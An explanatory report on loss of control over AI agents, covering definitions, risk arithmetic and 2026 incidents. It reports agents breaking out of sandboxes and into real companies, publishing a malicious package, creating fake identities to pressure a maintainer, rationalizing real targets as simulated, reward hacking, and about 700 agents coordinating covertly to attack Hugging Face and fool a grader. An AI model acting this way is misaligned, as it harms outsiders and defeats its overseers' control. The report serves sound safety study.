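# Loss of control over AI agents: how it could happen, how a deployment could enlarge itself, and how the risk of each deployment is estimated

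## What counts as loss of control, and what counts as a deployment

Loss of control over an AI system is a state in which people cannot stop, correct or reverse what the system does, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about it in the early decades of computing, before such systems existed. It became a practical concern once companies began to sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organizations or people without authorization. People could still shut those agents down. To estimate how likely a worse outcome is for a particular use of a particular system, we must first define which events count as a loss of control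 and what counts as one deployment.

### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. The model only produces text. An ordinary program sends the model a prompt describing the task and the tools, reads the reply, carries out any command it contains, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops the program. A run is one agent working on one task from start to finish.

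In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains a problem with long runs. The prompt fills up with old steps until it confuses the model or exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. So designers let the main loop start a second loop with a fresh prompt that holds only what a single step requires, and the second loop can start others. It is therefore normal for agents to start other agents, and a growing number of agents is not by itself a sign of trouble.

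How much harm a run can do depends on the model and depends heavily on where people have deployed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, lists three features of the setting. Criticality is the importance of the systems the agent interacts with. A power grid or a bank, for example, is more critical than a photo album. Access is the set of channels through which the agent can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an account with a cloud provider. Permissions are what people have authorized it to do. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure could create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot running the same model could not.

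An AI agent's access can exceed its permissions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a place for trying out changes away from the live system, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found a token, a string that works as a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, but the token gave it access to the live storage. If the token had been limited to staging, the agent could not have used it to delete the customers' data.

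### Where people draw the line

PocketOS lost its data. Whether it also lost control depends on whom one asks.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly. At least one general-purpose AI system must be running with nobody in control of it, and people must be unable to regain control except at extreme cost, if at all. They treat the ordinary misbehavior of present systems separately, as a problem of reliability. Their definition includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2025 edition of the same report left the status of those cases unclear because it used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control".

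The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. It covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, so losing any one of these abilities is enough. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, point out that this arguably already includes a model that cheats on a test to get a high score, because its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further by including a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, covers a lot of ordinary faulty software. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss-of-control events,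 called the concept "poorly defined to date". The loosest usage includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

Stix and colleagues respond by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They sort events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and name three bands:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
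- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The way they arrived at the bands deserves a closer look. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Each cost then became a score between 0 and 100:

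score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction scenarios are at the top of the scale, at $550 trillion. The researchers based the upper limit of deviation on a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62.

This construction has two weaknesses. First, the least damaging of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, a score of 71, so none of them falls in the deviation band, where nearly everything observed so far belongs. Second, because they lacked better data, the researchers used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. They acknowledge this and consider the two roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but it means that both dimensions of their chart show the same quantity, and the chart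 has no place for an event that does little damage but is permanent. The vocabulary is still useful because it gives people different terms for a wiped database and the end of humanity.

### Systems that resist and people who let go

Most of these definitions suggest a system that escapes its operators' control. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control, in which the system behaves in ways that work against oversight, for example by disabling a monitor or hiding what it has done. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so broadly, for decisions and for important functions of society, that they no longer exercise the control they formally hold, even though the system does not resist it.

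There is some evidence for the first steps toward passive loss of control. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort. These are small effects in narrow tasks, far from a society that cannot switch off its AI systems. But they do show both parts of the mechanism, in which people lose skills they stop practicing and skip checks that take extra effort.

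*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency response, instead separates adversarial loss, in which a system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, from accidental loss. Accidental loss includes overdependence, but also groups of agents that interact faster than people can intervene. That last case doesn't fit well under "passive", because the operators may be watching closely but react too slowly. The proposal calls for something like a circuit breaker in accidental cases and an escalating response in adversarial ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from a slow accumulation of weaknesses that ends in a sudden break.

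The active and passive kinds also contribute to each other, which the paired terms tend to hide. Suppose a hospital has handed its scheduling, ordering and records to one system, and the system starts to misbehave. Somebody can shut it down, but the hospital then stops working, so regaining control is "extremely costly" even though the system did nothing clever to prevent it.

### Three cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to events. Agents have deleted a user's files, as at PocketOS, and have broken into a stranger's server and kept going until somebody stopped them. A third case, which has not happened, is a copy of a model that runs where nobody can shut it down.

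*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, by the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026), provides useful terms for the second and third. It distinguishes four things that news reports conflate. Breaking in is gaining unauthorized access to someone else's system, as human hackers do. Breaking out is leaving the environment in which people have confined the agent, usually a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). In a full escape, the model itself ends up running on machines its operators do not control. In insider infiltration, a system working inside an organization misuses access it was given for its work. Sourbut says the first two have already happened and considers the last two hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

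| Case | Outside anyone's control, recovery extremely costly or impossible? | People unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down? | Apollo's degree | Sourbut's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a user's files | No | Arguably yes | Deviation | None of the four |
| Agent breaks into a stranger's server, is stopped | No | Yes | Deviation, unless the damage is enormous | Breaking in, often after breaking out |
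| Copy that nobody can shut down | Yes | Yes | Depends on the damage it does | Full escape |

Stix and colleagues discuss a case much like the first one, in which a coding system wiped a production database although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. They conclude that the European definition would cover this case and that the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* would not, because regaining control was simple. That seems right. The data may be lost permanently even if people regain control of the agent within a second, and definitions based on recovering control depend only on whether people can stop the system, not on whether they can undo the harm.

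The second case describes the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, rates warning signs on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates this incident and two other disclosures from that summer at Level 2, because the behavior had moved from test systems to real ones and several warning signs pointed the same way. A graded scale can therefore mark the incident as serious, while a yes-or-no definition classifies it as not loss of control, the same as a mistyped command.

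The third case, a copy that runs on forgotten hardware and does little, doesn't fit Apollo's bands well. Such a copy is permanent and almost harmless. It fully meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but it is neither easy to contain, as a deviation should be, nor greatly damaging, as a bounded loss should be. Nobody could correct the copy if its behavior changed, so the stricter reading, in which the loss has already occurred, seems safer for judging risk.

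Insider infiltration is missing from the table because it can happen without any visible event. Alarms designed to detect outside intruders don't help against a system that people have already given access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat the models they deploy as they treat employees who might turn against them, because these models may have access to classified information, restricted networks and cleared staff.

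### One deployment, three possible counts

A deployment is the use of a model in a given setting with given permissions, inside or outside the company that made it. It usually includes many runs. The phrase "risk per deployment" is ambiguous because people use it for the risk from a single run, from one customer's installation over its lifetime, or from the release of a model to everybody, and these risks can differ by a factor of millions.

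Anthropic's disclosure shows how a failure rate depends on what is counted. IST reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to an organization's systems. That is one failure in about 23,500 if each run counts separately, or one in 47,002 if each incident does. Counted by model, three different models had at least one failure, which sounds far worse but describes the same events. The rate also depends on the exposure, the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred, which is the correct denominator. Runs with no live internet connection could not have failed in this way, so they should be left out. If a tenth of the runs had such a connection, the rate among them would be one in about 2,350.

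How common a milder problem appears also depends on whether users or messages are counted. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the users active in a given week and in 0.03% of messages, a fivefold difference.

Moving from one unit to another takes a little arithmetic. If each run fails with probability *p*, and runs fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

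1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*, the chance of failure in a single run, is one in 100,000. A customer whose installation makes 200 runs a day makes 73,000 in a year and has a 52% chance of at least one failure. A model release that serves ten million runs can expect about 100 failures. All three figures describe the same system, so a risk figure is ambiguous unless it states whether it covers one run, one customer's use over a year, or a whole release.

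The assumption of independence also often fails. Anthropic's six runs count as three incidents because runs in the same faulty environment shared the same fault. The Hugging Face attack is a more extreme case. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that outside investigators found about 700 agents took part. The attack could count as 700 failures or as one, and an insurer and an engineer might reasonably prefer different counts.

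### Deployments that enlarge themselves

All of this arithmetic assumes that people have already decided the number of runs, *n*. That assumption fails in a self-amplifying deployment, whose own operation causes more of the system to run, or gives it wider access, than people decided beforehand.

Whether a case qualifies depends mostly on the phrase "beyond what people decided beforehand." Newport's nested loops do not qualify if the operator allowed them, and neither does cloud software that starts more copies of a model when more customers arrive. An agent that may start ten helpers and obtains fifty through someone else's account qualifies. The PocketOS agent also meets the literal definition for a few moments, because its own work gave it access that nobody had decided on. But only cases in which the gain lasts and makes the next gain easier deserve the name.

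A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It differs from a self-amplifying deployment, which may grow with human knowledge, and it may never grow itself.

A deployment could enlarge itself in three ways. In one, an agent recruits other agents that people had started for separate jobs and changes what they do, so no new copy has to start. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), describes agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages. Green argues that replacing the store with email or shared documents, and the test agents with personal assistants, would provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer.

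Agents can also copy themselves, by starting more instances of the model or by moving its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) to other machines. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers presented a set of weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server. Doing this outside the laboratory, where no one supplies the server, is much harder.

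In the remaining route, people extend the system's use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes a "human-led trajectory" in which developers and customers place capable systems in increasingly sensitive settings with ever wider permissions, perhaps because they underestimate the risk or want the short-term gain. Although people decide each step, the deployment still counts as self-amplifying if the system's own output drives the extension, whether through good results on small jobs, people's dependence on it or persuasion, and if nobody chose the overall extent. A company's planned rollout to 10,000 desks doesn't count, because the company chose that extent in advance.

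### The quarrel over "rogue"

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about the word "rogue". Many people who study or write about AI object, for several different reasons, to saying that agents "go rogue".

One objection to the word "rogue" is that it attributes motives. In Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, a cybersecurity expert argues that capability is not intent and blames careless engineers for the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who thought that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Another objection is that the word obscures who is accountable. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli argues that humanlike language takes the blame off the people who designed the system, and cites a warning from the Associated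 Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Brinsa similarly complains that companies can conveniently blame an agent that "goes rogue" when someone has left a powerful token in a file.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue on philosophical grounds that a machine that would do anything to fulfill a harmless request is a contradiction. To be that dangerous in the real world, it would need general intelligence, which they hold includes the ability to notice when a command has become absurd. Their argument depends on the claim that competence in an open world requires reflection on one's goals. The Hugging Face agents are a difficult example for that claim. By IST's account, they carried out roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, chaining several security flaws together, to solve a test problem. They got a long way without questioning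 whether the exercise was worth it. Archer and Suhendra do grant that such systems pose risks.

In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström answers the argument from motives. He accepts that the OpenAI agents kept the objective they were given, but replies that the paperclip maximizer does too. That machine, from a well-known thought experiment, ruins the world because somebody asked it to make paperclips. If it also "didn't go rogue", the phrase is no reason for comfort.

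The claim that agents only do as they are told is also factually doubtful. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish them on a public website.

The critics are right that "rogue" explains nothing and can shield a negligent company. But their objection doesn't apply to the main definitions, which depend on what people can still do. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about its inner states. A few of the looser definitions do refer to motives. The Senate bill describes a system that "pursues goals" other than the intended ones, and adversarial loss of control involves a system that "intentionally seeks" to undermine its overseers. Both would work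 as well, and start fewer arguments, if they referred to behavior that defeats oversight. Questions of blame could then focus on the people who granted the access. Even an agent with no aim of its own can meet the strict definition of Bengio and colleagues if it does its assigned task in a way that leaves no one able to control it.

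## How an agent with an assigned task ends up outside its limits

An agent can break into a stranger's computer because it is trying to finish its assigned task. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models did this during security exercises. In an assessment of the incidents dated September 9, Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond solving the exercise. Several ordinary conditions occurring together can explain such behavior, even if the agent has no aims of its own.

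Companies improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Persistence often leads to high scores, so the model becomes persistent. Later, somebody gives the agent a task that is very hard, or impossible within its limits, perhaps because the machine it needs has gone down. Some way out of those limits is open, such as an internet connection that nobody knew about, and the agent uses it. The agent then sees signs that it has gone outside its limits, and interprets them in whatever way lets it continue.

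### The four Anthropic incidents

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers three of the incidents. The September assessment adds a fourth, which the first search missed, bringing the total from six runs to seven.

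In every case Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems that were in bounds, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The earliest incident, from January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command, which failed because of a second misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it explored its surroundings and reached a machine that belonged to an outside party, where it found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's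 personal information. The run ended only when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then discovered a real company with a name nearly identical to the fictional company's. In its written reasoning, the model described the website and its users as real. It downloaded the users' email addresses, deleted an account and collected chat histories, and it stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

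An internal research model lost its target because the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested at length whether it was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model mistook the neighboring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Then it noticed the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. It was the only model in the four incidents that stopped because it recognized a real target.

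Claude Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It read in the fictional company's documents that a user would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, and it took over a thousand actions looking for one, at times also looking for a phone number and money to pay for it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another.

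Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic attributes the behavior to two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

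A model can get its facts wrong or fail to check its assumptions, and it can have one fault without much of the other. Opus 4.7 had most of its facts right, since it described the company as real, but it attacked on the untested assumption that the organizers had arranged for this. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. The internal research model, by contrast, made some effort to find out where it was but misread the results.

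To measure the bias, researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time and without the rest of the context. The fresh instances judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, in the period when it was considering whether the system was real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

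These comparisons probably overstate the bias. The researchers asked the fresh instances directly whether the output looked real, whereas Mythos 5 often didn't address the question during the incident. The fresh instances also lacked the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts such a statement has some reason to discount evidence against it.

The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to excuse. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on the plan to upload the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

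Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, one tool's output described a real environment. The output of such tools can be made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

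In a resampling experiment, researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen action, change a detail in it and let the model continue from there many times. If the model then behaves differently, the changed detail probably mattered.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real, just before it committed to the upload | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (around 45%) |
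| Mythos 5 | Added one line stating plainly that the machine was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's limits | 90% stopped at once; only 40% did if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | Nothing; replayed from the point where it had stopped | 5.5% backed off within ten actions |
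| Internal research model | Offered a way to end a broken task without penalty | All quit within four turns of losing the target |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% acted against the company, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% did, nearly all of them only reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm note from the operator prohibiting access | None did |

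The first result is the most troubling. Mythos 5's doubts that it was in a simulation rose eightfold, but its conduct hardly changed until someone stated the facts so plainly that no other interpretation remained. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed everything was simulated, more doubt should have led to fewer attacks.

The reminders are useful in practice, but their effect fades quickly. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent actions outweigh an instruction that is only a few turns old. It found the same pattern in the other two incidents it analyzed in depth. A limit stated once, at the start of a 30-hour run, may therefore offer little protection by the end.

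The 5.5% figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't know whether a model that fails to back off once is likely to fail again. If each stretch of ten actions gave the internal research model an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would have about a 43% chance of doing so within 100 actions and would almost certainly stop eventually. If one failure instead makes another likely, the model could go on indefinitely.

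One weakness of resampling is that the model starts from a transcript in which it is already misbehaving and may simply continue in the same style. Anthropic also used other AI models to classify most of the results. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### What training contributed

Anthropic suspects that the main reason agents exceed their limits is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that two kinds of faulty training task contribute disproportionately to bad behavior: those a model can cheat on and those it cannot solve without cheating. A model rewarded for getting around obstacles in training may continue to treat limits as obstacles afterward.

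In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, misconfiguration or being broken. It reinstated the flagged tasks once they were fixed, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in use.

To see what these faults can cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had hacked or could hack. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Reward hacking can evidently produce such behavior.

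It is less clear whether this produced the incidents. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, the rate would be expected to rise as training went on, but it did not. Anthropic found no single root cause of the incidents.

Agents may also exceed their limits partly because so much of their training takes place in simulated settings. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one example, it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was working in a sandbox. The setting was in fact simulated, but a model that is usually right to assume this may make the same assumption on the open internet.

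Anthropic also now regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had practiced on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it could earn the reward only by accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. That version's training also penalized unnecessary questions, which might discourage an agent from checking whether it has permission. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more practice in accepting limits averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

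### Replications in a simulated setting

The incidents comprise only seven runs, too few to compare models. Anthropic therefore built a simulation of them, a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Another AI system simulated the environment. Researchers counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

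Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out after Mythos 5 and, as Anthropic says, their lower figures are an improvement on that model. But Opus 4.7, the older model that attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12%, so Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model rather than part of a steady improvement.

A second test supports the claim of progress better. It used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, which is inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication. The test also shows that the behavior occurs outside hacking exercises.

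Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these percentages as forecasts. The AI system that simulates the environment tries to draw out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often real users assign impossible tasks with unclear permissions. And in every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the test cannot show what the same model would do if it believed the people and systems were real.

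### The British incident, and Meta and Google

In a separate incident with Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the network was open on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

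In some of these runs, faulty prompts made the challenge look unsolvable within its scope. AISI thinks the prompts contributed to the agent's behavior but don't fully explain it, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The rate in the replication was far higher, at 82%, even though the replication covered similar behavior and counted only severe acts. The gap supports Anthropic's suspicion that its simulated rates are too high.

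*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reconstructed the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 again often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators take bad behavior in a simulation seriously even when the model has written that it is in one. This partly answers Anthropic's last caution, since an agent that attacks despite saying that real people would be harmed cannot be relying entirely on the belief that no one would be.

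XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training has really improved the newer models or whether they behave better because they are aware of being tested.

Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

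### Operational failure or misalignment

On July 30, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as people intend. By August 31, the company blamed both its security arrangements and the models' reasoning. On September 9, it called the behavior misaligned.

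The same incidents were later studied with a different method. The July account came out a week after the review began and relied mainly on what the models had written. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that it believed this. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. In the resampling results, Mythos 5 went ahead about as often regardless of how real the network looked, which undermined the idea that it had made an honest mistake.

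The most hopeful part of Anthropic's July account was that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognized a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but this model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, which offers little support for that suggestion.

There is still a good case for the operational reading. Anthropic told the models something false, set no limits on where they could search and instructed them to attack. One model tried eight times to quit but could not, and another quit as soon as it had the option. Clear notices stopped Opus 4.7. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In every case IST reviewed, including those at OpenAI and AISI, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time and there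 was some path to the internet. People can fix all of these without understanding a model's reasoning.

The case for misalignment rests on differences between models. In the same simulated exercise with an impossible task, Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful in 12% of runs and Mythos 5 did so in 82%. A faulty setup cannot explain that difference, because both models had the same setup. The British incident also supports this case, since no one had left a connection open by mistake and deceiving a volunteer programmer was not part of the exercise.

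For judging a deployment, the two readings describe two factors of one product:

P(agent oversteps) = P(a way out is open) × P(agent takes it, given that it is open)

The July reading is about the first factor and the September reading about the second. Sealing an exercise can bring the first factor close to zero. But many useful deployments need the internet, other people's software and real accounts, so they nearly always have a way out, and their safety depends much more on the second factor. This makes the September reading more important outside the laboratory, even if the July reading is right about the easiest fix.

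Monitoring could reduce the harm in either case, though not reliably. Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors catch these behaviors. It also found that one of its after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because of a weakness the company is now trying to fix.

So far the detailed evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff. The investigation was to run for eight weeks initially, with an option to extend, and is also due to cover the Opus 4.6 incident that Anthropic has examined only briefly. METR had apparently not published the results by early December 2026. It has published two pieces of separate work on Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes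 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research.

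## How agents draw other agents into unauthorized work

AI agents doing unauthorized work can expand the effort by recruiting other agents, without anyone starting more agents for it. The recruits contribute their computing budgets, their access and whatever they discover. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another worked together through an improvised message channel.

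A simple product gives the size of such an effort:

agents in the effort = agents running × share that find the channel × share of those that join

People fix the number of running agents when they launch them. Recruitment raises the share of those agents that find the channel and the share of those finding it that join the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the channel, and 58% of those joined the attack. If the total was 30,000, for example, then 4% found the channel. Unlike copying, recruitment cannot involve more agents than people have already started, and it loses each recruit when that agent's run ends. That limit can still be high. If all 30,000 had found the channel and joined at the same rate, the attack would have involved 17,500 agents. This is an upper bound, since many of the agents had tasks they could solve and little reason to look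 for the channel.

### A message board that came back

The channel first appeared two months before the attack, while OpenAI was training new models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a file it could not reach. It asked for the file in a note that it left in Artifactory, the store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own.

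OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. OpenAI reports that on June 27 a security alert led staff to the message board, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders handling the outage did not realize that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

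The agents had a new board running within about a day. Most of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. That training took place partly during the weeks when the old board existed. OpenAI thinks the model carried over habits from authorized teamwork, in which agents talk through an official tool. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

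The tests gave the agents a reason to look for help. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

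### From a request for help to an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same store, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

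Within hours the group had a general way to work out the flag for any task. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, but the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent the next several days trying to fool that imagined check.

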